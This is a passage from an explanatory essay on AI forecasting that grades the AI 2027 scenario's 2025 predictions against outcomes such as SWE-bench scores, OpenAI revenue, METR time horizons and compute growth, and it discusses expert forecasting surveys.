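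Adding parts to a forecasting model doesn't always make it more reliable, because the forecaster has to choose the shape of each part's curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, split METR's time horizon into the ability of a base model and a multiplier for reasoning. Progress eventually levels off if both parts follow S-shaped curves, but not if they follow exponential ones. The S-shaped version fitted the 15 leading models much better, but Ge and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they had used to estimate the curves. They present the result as a sign that such extrapolations are fragile, not as a forecast.

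### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote it, also helped design the AI Digest survey. The scenario includes figures for both inputs and results, so readers can compare how accurate each has been. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the scenario's quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025.

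| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon (80% success) | As plotted in a graph | 0.66 of the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Higher than the later estimate | Well behind pace |
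| Growth in compute | Continued growth | Mostly on pace |

The largest training run may be an exception to the last row. The group was very unsure, but its best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

Compute is on pace but several results are behind, which suggests that the forecasters had good inputs but expected too much from them. The group's averages add to this impression. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%. Averaging by category, so that compute counts only once, gives a lower figure. The group prefers the second average because most of its uncertainty is about what capability a given amount of compute will produce.

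The lagging results, taken individually, don't support that diagnosis very well. The time-horizon graph contained a mistake. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the group's own model, so the shortfall was an inconsistency between the graph and the model, caused only by the mistake in the graph.

The forecast for the speed-up of AI research also started from a wrong value. AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, and it says its estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, attributes most of the low grade to the lowered starting estimate rather than to slower growth. The SWE-bench Verified forecast may have had the same problem, since the scenario started from 72%, which is suspiciously close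 to o3's best-of-five score.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He says its overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing, but a scenario isn't a list of median forecasts. The group's staff did well when they gave actual forecasts in the AI Digest survey. Three who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st of about 413 people on its leaderboard.

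The group also used its grade to look ahead. At 65% of the original pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the group expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and with that slower growth its model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. The 65% figure alone would have given no reason to make this adjustment.

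The Forecasting Research Institute is building a longer record with a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders and other experts, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the survey's fourth round, which asked about both AI's contribution to AI research and the construction of very large data centres. Once these questions resolve, analysts can check whether the people who were wrong about construction were also wrong about research. To trace one error to the other, they would still need conditional questions of the kind the tournament lacked.
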